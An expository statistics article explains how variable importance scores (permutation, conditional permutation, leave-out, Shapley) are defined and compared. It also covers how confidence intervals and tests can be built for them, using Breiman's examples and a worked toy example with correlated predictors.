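# Statistical inference for variable importance: confidence intervals, significance tests and rankings of predictors

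## What is a variable importance score, and why is a ranked list not yet evidence?

A variable importance score is a number that measures how much a prediction depends on one of its inputs. The inputs are called *predictors*, features or covariates, and might include a patient's age or the result of a blood test. The *outcome* is what the predictors are used to predict, such as whether the patient survives. A *prediction model* is a fixed function that turns predictor values into a prediction of the outcome. An *algorithm* is a procedure that takes a data set and returns a prediction model, so the same algorithm will return different models from different data.

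We judge a model using a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. For a numerical outcome, the usual loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the loss is often 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The *expected loss* is the average loss over the whole population. We can't observe the whole population, so we estimate the expected loss with the average over a sample.

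The most familiar score is permutation importance, also called model reliance, which *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists among the most popular techniques for interpreting models. To compute it, an analyst records a trained model's average loss on a data set, then shuffles one predictor's column so that, for example, each patient gets some other patient's blood test while the rest of the row stays the same. The column still holds the same values, but they no longer carry any information about the outcome. The predictor's importance is the resulting rise in average loss. This score is *global*, meaning that it describes the model over a whole population and not the reasons behind one patient's prediction. Sorting the scores for all the predictors gives a ranked list, often drawn as a bar chart.

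### Where the scores came from

The recipe goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, whose 2001 paper *Random Forests* described a method that grows many decision trees, each on a random draw from the data, and predicts the class that most of the trees predict. Each draw misses some observations. To measure a predictor's importance, Breiman shuffled its values among the observations missing from a tree's draw and ran those observations through the tree. After doing this for every tree, he compared the forest's error rate with its error rate before the shuffling.

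In Breiman's diabetes example, predictor 2 had by far the highest importance score, followed by 8 and 6. He then refitted the forest on selected predictors. The error rate was 29.7% with predictor 2 alone and 23.1% with all the predictors. Adding predictor 8 to predictor 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding predictor 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. So the predictor ranked second added almost nothing to the first. Breiman explained this by imagining two identical predictors. A forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, but the second adds nothing to a model that already includes the first.

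The scores came from a single run of 1,000 trees, without error bars, but Breiman found their relative sizes fairly stable when he changed the forest's settings. He called the approach "only a beginning".

Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two camps in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Those in the first, which he put at 98% of the profession, assume that a particular kind of equation generated the data and estimate its coefficients. Those in the second treat the mechanism as unknown and look for the function that predicts best. The first camp gets its standard errors from the assumed equation, so analysts who drop the equation need another way to work out how far off an importance score might be.

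The essay also named the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models can predict about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear regression with five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 candidate subsets, and generally many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three possible equations of this kind, and only one predictor appears in more than one of them.

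His most detailed example was a data set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 predictors. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, identified predictors 7 and 11 as important. A random forest identified 12 and 17 instead, and its error rate was 12.3%, compared with 17.4% for the regression. Using either predictor 12 or predictor 17 alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better.

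Diaconis and Efron had analyzed data on the same patients years before. They repeated a selection of important variables on 500 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing patients at random, with replacement, from the original data set. None of the four variables originally selected appeared in more than 60% of the samples, and they concluded that nobody should take that selection too seriously. Breiman attributed this result to predictors 12 and 17 being surrogates for each other, so that when one enters a model the other stays out. Efron, commenting on Breiman's essay, replied that at least one of the pair appeared in 60% of the samples, while predictor 19 alone appeared in 59%. By that count, treating 12 and 17 as interchangeable puts them barely ahead of predictor 19.

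Efron then asked in what sense any of these variables was "important" or "not important". Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him for quite a while, and that importance "does not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition".

Statisticians have since studied both how reliable the scores are and what they mean. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, found that random forest scores are sensible for selecting variables in many applications but unreliable in some. Others asked which population quantity a score should estimate. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, separate fitted-model importance, which describes a particular fitted model or procedure, from population importance, which describes the population whatever the algorithm. They note that many fitted-model measures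 still lack valid confidence intervals. Without intervals, a gap between two variables' scores can look meaningful when it is mostly sampling variability, especially in modest samples or when correlated predictors share information.

### A small example and some vocabulary

An artificial population makes these questions easier to pin down, because its true equation is there to check against:

Y = X1 + 0.6 X3 + noise

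All the variables are normally distributed with mean zero. X1, X2, X3 and the noise each have variance 1. X1 and X2 have correlation 0.9, X3 is independent of both, and the noise is independent of all three. X2 does not appear in the equation because its coefficient is zero.

The importance of X2 depends on which other predictors are known. X2 is a good substitute for X1 when X1 is missing, and by itself it predicts Y better than X3 does, but it adds nothing once X1 and X3 are known. An analyst who has the data but not the equation does not know this in advance.

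A *target quantity*, or estimand, is the population number that a calculation is meant to approximate. For example, the errors of the model that predicts X1 + 0.6 X3 are pure noise, so its expected squared error, which is a target quantity, is exactly 1. An analyst with 400 rows of data might average the squared errors in those rows and get an *estimate* of 1.08.

The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next. For an average of independent values, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. The squared errors here have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the standard error of their average is 1.41/20, or about 0.07.

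A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, built by a rule meant to contain the target in a stated share of samples. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.94 to 1.22. *Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the interval actually contains its target. A "95%" interval that contains its target in only 70% of samples is defective. Coverage is defined only for a specific target, since the same interval may cover one quantity well and a closely related one badly.

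A *null hypothesis* is an exact statement about the population that we test by looking for evidence against it. For variable importance, it is usually the zero-importance null, that a variable's importance under a given definition is exactly zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence against the null, but a large one does not establish that the null is true, because the sample may have been too small. The p-value also does not measure how large the importance is.

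These methods rest on assumptions. In his comment on Breiman's essay, the statistician D. R. Cox wrote that they give the uncertainty under idealized conditions, and so often only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. An interval for an importance score, for example, can account for one reason the score might have been different and leave out others.

### Four ways a score could have come out differently

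Suppose the analyst draws 1,000 rows from the example population, fits a model on 500 of them, computes permutation importance on the other 500, and gets the order X1, X3, X2. What could have changed the importance scores?

The first source of variation in the scores is the random shuffle, so running the same code again on the same model and rows gives slightly different scores. Breiman's method corresponds to a single random shuffle. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead pair each row's value of the predictor with the remaining values of every other row. With 500 rows that makes 249,500 pairings, and it removes the randomness from shuffling. The shuffle is probably the smaller problem, though. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) separates the variation due to the shuffles from the variation due to the rows used for evaluation, and finds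 the second larger. An error bar based only on repeated shuffles therefore misses most of the variation, even for a single fixed model.

The score also depends on the evaluation sample. A different 500 rows would have given different average losses before and after shuffling. A standard error describes this sampling error, which shrinks as the number of rows grows. The evaluation rows should also be ones that were not used to fit the model, however many there are. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that predictors made of random noise can look important when the scores are computed on the training data.

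The training sample, and any randomness in the training, could also have been different. X1 and X2 are so strongly correlated that 500 rows give only a rough idea of how to divide the weight between them, and another 500 would divide it differently. Breiman reported that removing a random 2–3% of the data could give him quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. Rankings can change even when the data stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examined whether importance rankings survive retraining with another random seed, the number that starts off a program's random choices, and found instability in 68% of 77 public data sets. In its example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, and over 20 retrainings each can rank first about half the time. The paper used SHAP values, which divide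 each prediction among the predictors, so the 68% does not transfer directly to permutation importance. The mechanism should transfer, since it needs only two correlated predictors that can substitute for each other.

Whether an interval should include this variation depends on what the analyst wants to learn. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes the uncertainty for one fixed model from "learner" uncertainty, which adds the variation from refitting. A hospital that has already installed a model may care only about that model, but a researcher studying the disease will generally need to account for refitting as well.

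Finally, a predictor's score depends on which of several equally good models the analyst chooses. Fisher and colleagues describe two analysts whose models fit the data almost equally well but rely on entirely different predictors. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) makes the same point about the permutation score, which can be computed for any model but can give the same predictor a different value in each. In the running example, a linear regression fitted to plenty of data would give X2 a coefficient near zero. A random forest might assign X2 substantial importance, if Breiman's remark about identical predictors carries over to nearly identical ones. More evaluation rows would make both scores more precise but would not make them agree. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that when many models are equally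 good, data modellers cannot determine which one generated the data.

Retraining a model and choosing between models can overlap. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each of which gave a different picture. Someone rerunning the code would see this variation as training randomness, while someone who had to pick one solution to publish would be choosing among equally good models.

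A ranked list reports none of this. It doesn't even contain the gaps between the scores, so a near-tie for first place looks the same as a runaway lead. With the order X1, X3, X2 in hand, the analyst would still have to ask:

- Is X2 important at all? Its coefficient is zero, yet it carries most of the information in X1. The answer may turn on the definition and not on the data. Ewald and colleagues give a case with daily bike rentals, where permutation importance and leave-out importance (the rise in loss after refitting without the predictor) put the same leading predictors of one random forest in different orders. Error bars alone would not have settled which order to believe.
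- How far off might the score for X1 be, for this one model? And is there a corresponding number for the population, which would stay the same if the analyst switched algorithms?
- If the estimated importance of X2 is small but positive, could the true value be exactly zero?
- Is X1 really ahead of X3, or would another 1,000 rows reverse them?
- Could a model that predicts about as well have relied on X2 where this one relied on X1?
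- Suppose nobody had measured X1. X2 would then score highly, and the analyst would have no way of seeing from the list that its coefficient in the true equation is zero. What would the high score mean?

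## Which quantity is an importance score an estimate of?

Permutation importance and leave-out importance ordered the bike-rental predictors differently because the two scores estimate different population quantities.

### Five definitions

In the formulas below, E[ ] stands for an average over the population, L for the loss, Xj for the predictor of interest and X−j for all the other predictors.

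Permutation importance, or model reliance, concerns one fixed model f. Fisher and colleagues build it from two expected losses:

original loss = E[ L(Y, f(Xj, X−j)) ]

switched loss = E[ L(Y, f(Xj′, X−j)) ]

Here Xj′ is the predictor's value for another randomly drawn member of the population. Model reliance is the switched loss minus the original loss, or the switched loss divided by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the predictor, and a ratio of 2 means that switching the predictor's values doubles the loss. The ratio can be below 1, for instance when a model treats the relationship between the predictor and the outcome as positive but it is actually negative. The rest of this discussion uses the difference.

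Conditional permutation importance has the same form, except that Xj′ comes from someone with the same values of all the other predictors. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth. If we swap wealth only between people of the same age, the swapped values still contain the information wealth gives about age, so the loss rises only to the extent that the model uses information from wealth that age doesn't provide. With continuous predictors, almost nobody matches exactly, so the analyst usually has to model how one predictor depends on the rest.

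Leave-out importance involves two models, f with all the predictors and f−j without Xj:

leave-out importance = E[ L(Y, f−j(X−j)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Its usual abbreviation is LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". Fisher and colleagues prefer "algorithm reliance", because the two models share the algorithm and the difference does not measure how much either model relies on the predictor.

A predictor's value when used alone is the opposite extreme. It compares a model fj that has only Xj with the best constant prediction c:

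value alone = E[ L(Y, c) ] − E[ L(Y, fj(Xj)) ]

Shapley importance comes from game theory, where the same formula divides a payout among players. Let v(S) be the drop in expected loss when we go from the best constant prediction to a model that uses the set of predictors S. Now add the p predictors one at a time, in some order, and record how much v rises when Xj enters. Shapley importance is the average of that rise over all p! orders:

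Shapley importance = (1/p!) × sum over orders of [ v(those before Xj, plus Xj) − v(those before Xj) ]

Shapley importance averages the value a predictor adds over all orders in which the predictors can enter the model. The added value equals the predictor's leave-out importance when it enters last and its value as the only predictor when it enters first.

### One model or the whole population

These formulas do not settle which models to put into them. Zhao and Williamson distinguish two choices, which they call extrinsic and intrinsic importance.

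For population (intrinsic) importance, the full model is the function of all the predictors with the lowest expected loss, and the reduced model is the function with the lowest expected loss among those that ignore Xj. The importance of Xj is the reduced model's expected loss minus the full model's. It can't be negative, because the functions that ignore Xj are among the candidates for the full model. The definition doesn't depend on an algorithm, so two analysts using different software are estimating the same quantity.

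Fitted-model (extrinsic) importance uses the models that an algorithm returned, so its target depends on the training rows, the algorithm and its settings. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes an R package, divides this category further, into importance for one fixed model and importance for a learner refitted to new samples.

Under squared error, Zhao and Williamson give an exact formula for the gap between the two kinds of leave-out importance. Call a model's excess loss the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best model with the same predictors. Then:

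fitted-model importance − population importance = excess loss of the reduced model − excess loss of the full model

A poor full model makes a predictor look less important than it is, and a poor reduced model makes it look more important. If both models are equally poor, their errors can cancel, and the importance estimate may happen to be right.

Zhao and Williamson simulated 1,000 rows with 60 independent predictors and a yes-or-no outcome that depended on only two of them. The population importance of either relevant predictor was 0.071. The fitted-model importance was also 0.071 under logistic regression, which has the right form for this outcome, but it was 0.057 under linear regression. More rows would not remove this difference, because a straight line can't follow an S-shaped probability curve. Estimates of the population importance also depend on the algorithm, even though the definition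 does not. They averaged 0.062 with linear regression.

Zhao and Williamson also compared the two approaches on 611 HIV viruses, predicting which ones a particular antibody neutralizes from about 800 features in 14 biological groups. Both approaches ranked the same three groups among the highest. The fitted-model score was also fairly large for a group of sites where sugars attach to the virus's surface protein. They cautiously took this as a sign that those features were useful to the fitted models, possibly because the features overlapped with other groups.

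The running example shows how much the two targets can differ. Suppose an algorithm returns the model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3. Its expected squared error is 1.032, against 1 for the best possible predictor, X1 + 0.6 X3, so few analysts would notice a problem. The permutation importances of X1, X2 and X3 are 0.768, 0.288 and 0.72 for the returned model, and 2, 0 and 0.72 for the best predictor. X2 therefore matters to the returned model but not to the best predictor.

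### The example worked out

The table gives all five measures for the best possible predictors under squared error.

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | X1, X3, X2 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0 | 0.72 | X3, X1, X2 |
| Leave-out | 0.19 | 0 | 0.36 | X3, X1, X2 |
| Used alone | 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 | X1, X2, X3 |
| Shapley | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.36 | X1, X2, X3 |

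For permutation importance, the prediction error before shuffling is pure noise, with expected square 1. Shuffling X1 turns the error into X1 − X1′ + noise. These three parts are independent with variance 1 each, so the expected squared error becomes 3, a rise of 2. Shuffling X3 adds 0.6(X3 − X3′) to the error, which raises its expected square by 0.36 × 2 = 0.72. The best predictor does not contain X2, so shuffling X2 does not change the error.

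Conditional permutation shuffles X1 among people with the same X2. Within such a group, X1 has mean 0.9 X2 and variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the difference between two independent draws has variance 0.38. X3 is independent of the other predictors, so conditioning on them leaves its importance at 0.72.

In the *leave-out* measure, the best replacement for X1 is 0.9 X2, which misses by an amount with variance 0.19. Dropping X3 raises the prediction error by the full 0.36 because nothing can replace it. Dropping X2 does not raise the error.

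A predictor's importance when *used alone* is the amount by which it lowers expected squared error, compared with the best constant prediction. That constant is 0, and its expected squared error is the variance of Y, 1 + 0.36 + 1 = 2.36. A model with X1 alone lowers the error by 1. A model with X2 alone predicts 0.9 X2 and lowers it by 0.81. A model with X3 alone lowers it by 0.36.

The *Shapley value* of a predictor is the drop in loss when it enters the model, averaged over all orders of entry. X3 lowers the loss by 0.36 whenever it enters, so its value is 0.36. X1 lowers the loss by 1 if it enters before X2 and by 0.19 if it enters after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so its value is 0.595. X2 lowers the loss by 0.81 if it enters before X1 and by nothing if it enters after, so its value is 0.405. The three values sum to 1.36, the total drop in loss from using all the predictors.

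The leave-out values are exactly half the conditional permutation values. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, and Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that this holds in general for the best possible prediction functions under squared error. Leaving Xj out replaces the prediction with its average over the values Xj might take given the other predictors, which raises the expected squared error by the conditional variance of the prediction. Redrawing Xj raises it by twice that variance, because the prediction is replaced with a second independent draw, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Du and colleagues warn that this relationship may not hold under other losses.

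So the difference between X3's 0.72 in one row and 0.36 in the next does not reflect any disagreement about X3. The change in ranking does reflect a disagreement. X1 is first in three rows and X3 in two, and X2 is either second or last. The table contains no estimates, so more data would not remove these differences.

### What a non-zero value implies

Ewald and colleagues worked out what each measure shows about the relation between a predictor and the outcome. They distinguish two kinds of association. A predictor has an *unconditional* association with the outcome if knowing it alone helps to predict the outcome. It has a *conditional* association if it still helps when the other predictors are already known.

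Neither kind implies the other. X2 in the running example has the first without the second. The reverse happens when two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 if they land differently and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but both together determine it. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can provide insight into both kinds.

| Measure | What a non-zero value implies | Condition |
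|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Unconditional association | The predictor is independent of the other predictors, given the outcome |
| Conditional permutation | Conditional association, given all the others | None; holds for any model |
| Leave-out | Conditional association, given all the others | Both models are the best possible |
| Used alone | Unconditional association | The model is the best possible |
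| Shapley | Association given at least one set of the others, perhaps the empty set | The models are the best possible |

"Best possible" here means best under squared error or under cross-entropy, a loss that scores predicted probabilities.

The condition for permutation is much harder to meet than it looks, as the simplest counterexample from Ewald and colleagues shows. Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, let Y be unrelated to both, and take the model X1 − X2. The model always predicts 0, which is the best available prediction, and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling X1 breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3, so X1 has a permutation importance of 2 even though it is unrelated to Y.

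They found something very similar in a model trained on data. They generated 10,000 rows in which x2 was a nearly exact copy of x1 and the outcome depended on neither, then fitted a linear model with interactions to 70% of the rows. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, but it contained the terms 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which nearly cancel in real rows. Shuffling x1 turns these terms into 0.36 times the difference between two unrelated numbers, which adds about 0.26 to an expected squared error of about 0.01. Permutation importance therefore made both irrelevant variables look relevant. Conditional permutation and leave-out importance correctly identified the one predictor that was conditionally associated with the outcome.

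A predictor can have zero importance and still be associated with the outcome. Suppose a predictor affects only the spread of the outcome, so that high values make extreme outcomes more common in both directions. The best prediction under squared error is the average outcome, which does not depend on this predictor, so its importance is zero even though it carries information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues show that for the best possible models under cross-entropy, zero importance does imply no association, though their result for permutation importance also assumes independence conditions on the predictors.

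For the bike rentals, the leave-out scores indicate that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday each carry information about rentals that the other predictors lack. The top permutation scores support a weaker conclusion, that those predictors tend to share information with others or may have no association with rentals. These interpretations apply to the true scores. An estimated score is almost never exactly zero, so concluding from an estimate of 0.01 that the true importance is not zero requires a test.

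### The trouble with shuffling

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that the problem with shuffling a feature is that the model must then predict for combinations of values absent from its training data. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy status makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so those predictions depend on how the algorithm happens to extrapolate.

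Correlated measurements have the same problem in a less obvious form. In the running example, X1 and X2 differ by more than 1.34 in about 3 rows out of 1,000. Shuffling X1 raises that to about 340.

To see how this affects a ranking, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known linear equation with ten predictors. Five of them had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five were correlated. With the correlation at zero, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ordered the predictors correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, with 2,000 rows, the forests and the networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three predictors with the same coefficient, and often above a predictor whose coefficient was 1.2. Linear regression kept the right order. In this simulation, the ranking was distorted only when a flexible model was fitted to correlated predictors, which happens very often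 in practice.

Each tree in a forest divides the space of predictors into boxes and predicts the average training outcome in each box. If two predictors rise together, the training data lie along a diagonal, and the corners off the diagonal are empty. A box that covers an empty corner also extends to data at one end of the diagonal or the other. Even if only the first predictor matters, shuffling the second can move a row into an empty corner, where many of the trees predict an average from the wrong end of the diagonal. This changes the prediction and raises the loss, so the irrelevant second predictor gets a positive score. Neural networks instead make predictions in the empty corners that vary a great deal from one training run to the next.

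Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that avoid making the model predict where it has no data, such as conditional permutation or refitting. All of these need at least one more model, either of the outcome without Xj or of Xj given the rest. On hourly bike-rental data, temperature ranked high under the forest's standard permutation score but quite low when they shuffled temperature and then refitted the forest.

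One of two replies is that a model's reliance on a predictor is worth knowing, whatever it reveals about the world. Fisher and colleagues chose the word "reliance" over "importance" to make clear that they are describing prediction models. The uses they list include finding out which predictors need precise measurement and which circumstances might make the model fail. In the linear model with the cancelling terms, a faulty sensor for x1 would ruin the predictions, so the permutation score is a true and useful warning even though x1 has no connection with the outcome.

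This reply seems right to me as far as it goes—

it covers sensor faults and data-entry errors, which can produce any combination of values. It does not cover the pregnant man, since no such patient will arrive and the model's prediction for one has no practical consequence. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that impossible combinations can influence the unrestricted score, and they count it as an advantage of the conditional version that it avoids them.

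The other reply, from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, concerns the target. They dispute the view of Ewald and colleagues that permutation importance is suited only to unconditional association. They replace the fitted model in the formula with the best possible model. Under standard assumptions, such as noise that is independent of the predictors, a predictor's permutation importance is then zero exactly when it has no *conditional* association with the outcome. In the table above, X2 predicts Y well by itself but still gets 0, because the best model does not use it. On this view, extrapolation is a fault in the estimate, and it should diminish as the fitted model approaches the best one.

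Both sides can be right, since one describes fitted models and the other describes an ideal model. The practical question is how close a fitted model comes to the ideal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report experiments in which many kinds of model largely learn to ignore irrelevant predictors. The inflated ranks of strongly correlated predictors in Hooker and Mentch's simulations fell as the data grew, but were still too high at 5,000 rows.

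### Should a stand-in get any credit?

Nobody disputes the arithmetic in the table of values. The dispute is over which row deserves the name "importance" when predictors are correlated.

Verdinelli and Wasserman object to leave-out importance because it suffers from *correlation distortion*, as they call it. X1 has a larger coefficient than X3 but a smaller leave-out importance, only because X2 can substitute for X1. If X2 were a perfect copy of X1, the leave-out importance of X1 would be zero however strongly the outcome depended on it. Verdinelli and Wasserman do not think Shapley values solve this problem. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues recount the criticism, Shapley values require estimates for a great many subsets of predictors (over a million with 20 predictors), some of these estimates are bound to be poor, and their weighted average does not correspond to anything tangible, such as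 a share of explained variance.

Verdinelli and Wasserman want a score that ignores correlation between predictors and equals the squared coefficient when the true equation is linear. One of their proposals divides leave-out importance by the part of the predictor's variance that the other predictors can't account for. In the running example this gives the squared coefficients: 0.19/0.19 = 1 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.36 for X3. The method is weak when two predictors are nearly identical, because the analyst is then dividing one tiny estimate by another.

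Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that ignoring correlation is always desirable. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap, and someone who wants to know what each contributes by itself may want to lower both scores for that reason. They propose one requirement, the *minimal axiom*: importance is zero exactly when the predictor has no conditional association with the outcome given all the others. Shapley importance violates this axiom, and so does a predictor's value when used alone. These measures give X2 scores of 0.405 and 0.81, respectively, although it adds nothing to X1 and X3, so a scientist who treats a positive score as a discovery would make a false one. Permutation, leave-out and rescaled leave-out importance all satisfy the axiom under the usual assumptions, but they still disagree about whether X1 or X3 comes first.

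Du and colleagues defend giving credit, for some purposes, to predictors that stand in for others. They distinguish *selection*, which aims to choose predictors without redundancy, from *attribution*, which aims to describe which measurements carry the signal. Genes that work together tend to be active together, and a biologist may want to know all the genes that carry a signal, including those that another gene could replace. Leave-out importance suits selection, but it suits attribution less well because it can give zero to every member of a group that carries most of the signal.

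Their alternative, *disentangled importance*, first converts the predictors into new variables that are independent of one another. It then computes leave-out importance for the new variables, so that correlation doesn't affect the scores, and assigns the results to the original predictors according to how strongly each varies with each new variable. When the predictors are normally distributed and the equation is linear, this reproduces an older way of dividing up explained variance. In the running example, that older formula gives 0.595, 0.405 and 0.36, the same as Shapley importance. Wasserman is an author of both this proposal and the rescaled leave-out score, which gives X2 a score of 0 instead of 0.405.

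Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that disentangled importance satisfies the minimal axiom only for the converted variables, so it can inflate the scores of irrelevant predictors and produce many false discoveries. Du and colleagues would not count these as discoveries, because in their view a large score does not show that a predictor is indispensable or adds anything to the others. They also concede that the score depends on how one converts the predictors, so disentangled importance is a family of target quantities.

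Fixing the purpose resolves most of the dispute. A researcher who claims that X2 contains information found nowhere else in the data needs a measure that satisfies the minimal axiom, and such a measure gives X2 a score of 0. A clinic that can't afford to measure X1 or X3 needs to know how well X2 predicts without them, and that score is 0.81. The score of 0.405 is harder to connect to a decision because it averages over situations with and without X1, although it is convenient that these scores add up to the total.

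When predictors are strongly correlated, any of these one-at-a-time scores can also miss their joint contribution. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing or shuffling correlated predictors jointly and then refitting. In the running example, dropping X1 gives a score of 0.19 and dropping X2 gives 0, but dropping both gives 1, nearly three times the score for dropping X3.

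## Can the reliance of one fitted model be given a confidence interval?

An analyst can compute a confidence interval for one fitted model's reliance if they finish the model before using the rows that will evaluate it. Once the model from the running example, 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3, is final, its permutation importances of 0.768, 0.288 and 0.72 are fixed population numbers, like the average height in a population, and 500 fresh rows are enough to estimate each one with a standard error.

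### Averaging over all pairs

Fisher and colleagues estimate the original loss with the ordinary average over the n rows. For the switched loss, they average over all pairings of different rows:

estimated switched loss = 1/(n(n − 1)) × sum over all i ≠ j of L(Y from row j, f(Xj from row i, X−j from row j))

This estimate is unbiased because any two different rows are independent, so the expected loss of every pairing is exactly the switched loss. The sum leaves out pairings of a row with itself, which would only reproduce the row's original loss and pull the importance towards zero. The difference between the two estimated losses is therefore also unbiased, but dividing one by the other generally introduces a small bias into the ratio.

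The 249,500 pairings reuse the same 500 rows, so they contain far less information than 249,500 independent rows would. Statisticians call an average over all pairs in a sample a *U-statistic*, and Wassily Hoeffding worked out the theory in 1948. In large samples, a U-statistic behaves like an average of n independent contributions, one from each row, so its distribution approaches the normal curve and the usual 95% interval applies. To get the standard error, the analyst first computes, for each pair of rows, the average rise in loss from swapping the two rows' values. A row's contribution is the average of these rises over all the pairs that include it. The standard error is twice the standard deviation of the contributions, divided by √n, where the factor of two arises because every pair involves two rows.

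For the fixed model and 500 fresh rows, this theory gives:

| Predictor | True importance to this model | Standard error | 95% interval if the estimate were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.768 | 0.073 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| X2 | 0.288 | 0.041 | 0.21 to 0.37 |
| X3 | 0.72 | 0.071 | 0.58 to 0.86 |

The interval for X2 rightly excludes zero, because this model does use X2.

With 500 rows, Breiman's single shuffle uses only about 500 of the 249,500 possible pairings of one row with another row's predictor value. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) shows that one shuffle gives an unbiased estimate if no value stays in its own row. An ordinary random shuffle leaves one value in place on average, which multiplies the expected score by (n − 1)/n, a reduction of 0.2% with 500 rows. Dividing the average over all possible shuffles by that factor gives the all-pairs estimate.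 When n is too large to compute all the pairs, Fisher and colleagues split the sample in half and swap the predictor's values between the halves. The resulting estimate is still unbiased and needs only n loss calculations.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, give a simpler standard error. They record the rise in loss for each row, averaged over several replacement values, and divide the standard deviation of these rises by √n. With many replacement values per row, this gives about 0.060 for X1 in the running example, compared with 0.073 in the table. The formula treats the replacement values as draws from a known distribution, but they come from the same 500 rows. Conditional permutation importance has a related problem, because its replacement values come from a fitted model of the predictor. Molnar and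 colleagues acknowledge that their intervals leave out the error in that model.

### Reusing the training rows

The U-statistic results hold for a model fixed in advance. They do not hold when reliance is estimated on the training rows, because the algorithm chose the model for its low loss on those rows.

Theorem 5 of Fisher and colleagues avoids this problem with a *uniform bound*, which limits the estimation error for every model in a class at the same time. If the largest error in the class is small, the error for the model the algorithm picked must be small too, however it was picked.

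The theorem requires a known upper limit on the loss of any single prediction, and an upper limit on the average switched loss. It also requires every model's average original loss in the sample to stay above some positive number, because importance is a ratio here and could grow without limit if the original loss approached zero. The theorem measures the flexibility of the class by its *covering number*, the smallest number of reference functions needed so that each model in the class has one whose loss differs from its own by at most r on average, whatever the distribution of the data. Under these conditions, with a chosen probability such as 95%, no model's estimated reliance differs from its true reliance by more than q. More rows and a smaller r reduce q, and a larger covering number increases it.

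The bound can require a very large sample to be useful. Suppose the outcome is yes-or-no, the class contains a million models, and none of them has an error rate below 0.2 in the sample. With 500 rows and 95% probability, q is about 2.6. The reliance ratio can't exceed 5 in this setting, so the bound rules out very little. With 50,000 rows, q falls to about 0.4, which is still wide. If the class is flexible enough to memorize any data set, the covering number may be so large that the theorem gives no useful limit.

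Fisher and colleagues concede that such weak assumptions make their intervals too wide to be practical, and they use a bootstrap when they analyze data. The theorem shows that holding out rows is not necessary in principle, but an analyst with a flexible algorithm and a few thousand rows should still hold some out.

### Repeated shuffles are not repeated samples

Error bars on importance scores often show the spread of results from shuffling each predictor many times. Every shuffle uses the same evaluation rows, so the spread doesn't show how the scores would vary with different rows. Averaging over shuffles is still sensible, and *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) treats it as an approximation to the full calculation.

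In the running example, with 500 evaluation rows, the score for X1 has a standard deviation of about 0.064 between shuffles. If the analyst averages 100 shuffles, the standard error of that average is 0.0064. A "95%" interval based on this standard error extends only 0.013 either side of the estimate and would contain the true importance in about 14% of samples. Another 900 shuffles would narrow the interval and reduce its coverage further.

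An analyst who plots the full spread of the single shuffles would come closer here, with 0.064 against the correct 0.073, but the two values won't always be this close. For a linear model under squared error, the spread across shuffles depends only on variances and correlations, while the sampling error also depends on how often the predictor takes extreme values. With a heavy-tailed predictor such as income, the sampling error can be much larger than the spread across shuffles.

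The standard error takes almost no extra computation, because it comes from losses that the analyst has already computed for each row. *Confident Feature Ranking* also bases its uncertainty estimates on the variation between rows.

### When the training could have gone differently

An interval that also accounts for refitting needs a different target, which Molnar and colleagues call *learner-PFI* (PFI is permutation feature importance). It is the average importance over all models the same algorithm would produce from new training samples of the same size. They call the importance to one fixed model *model-PFI*.

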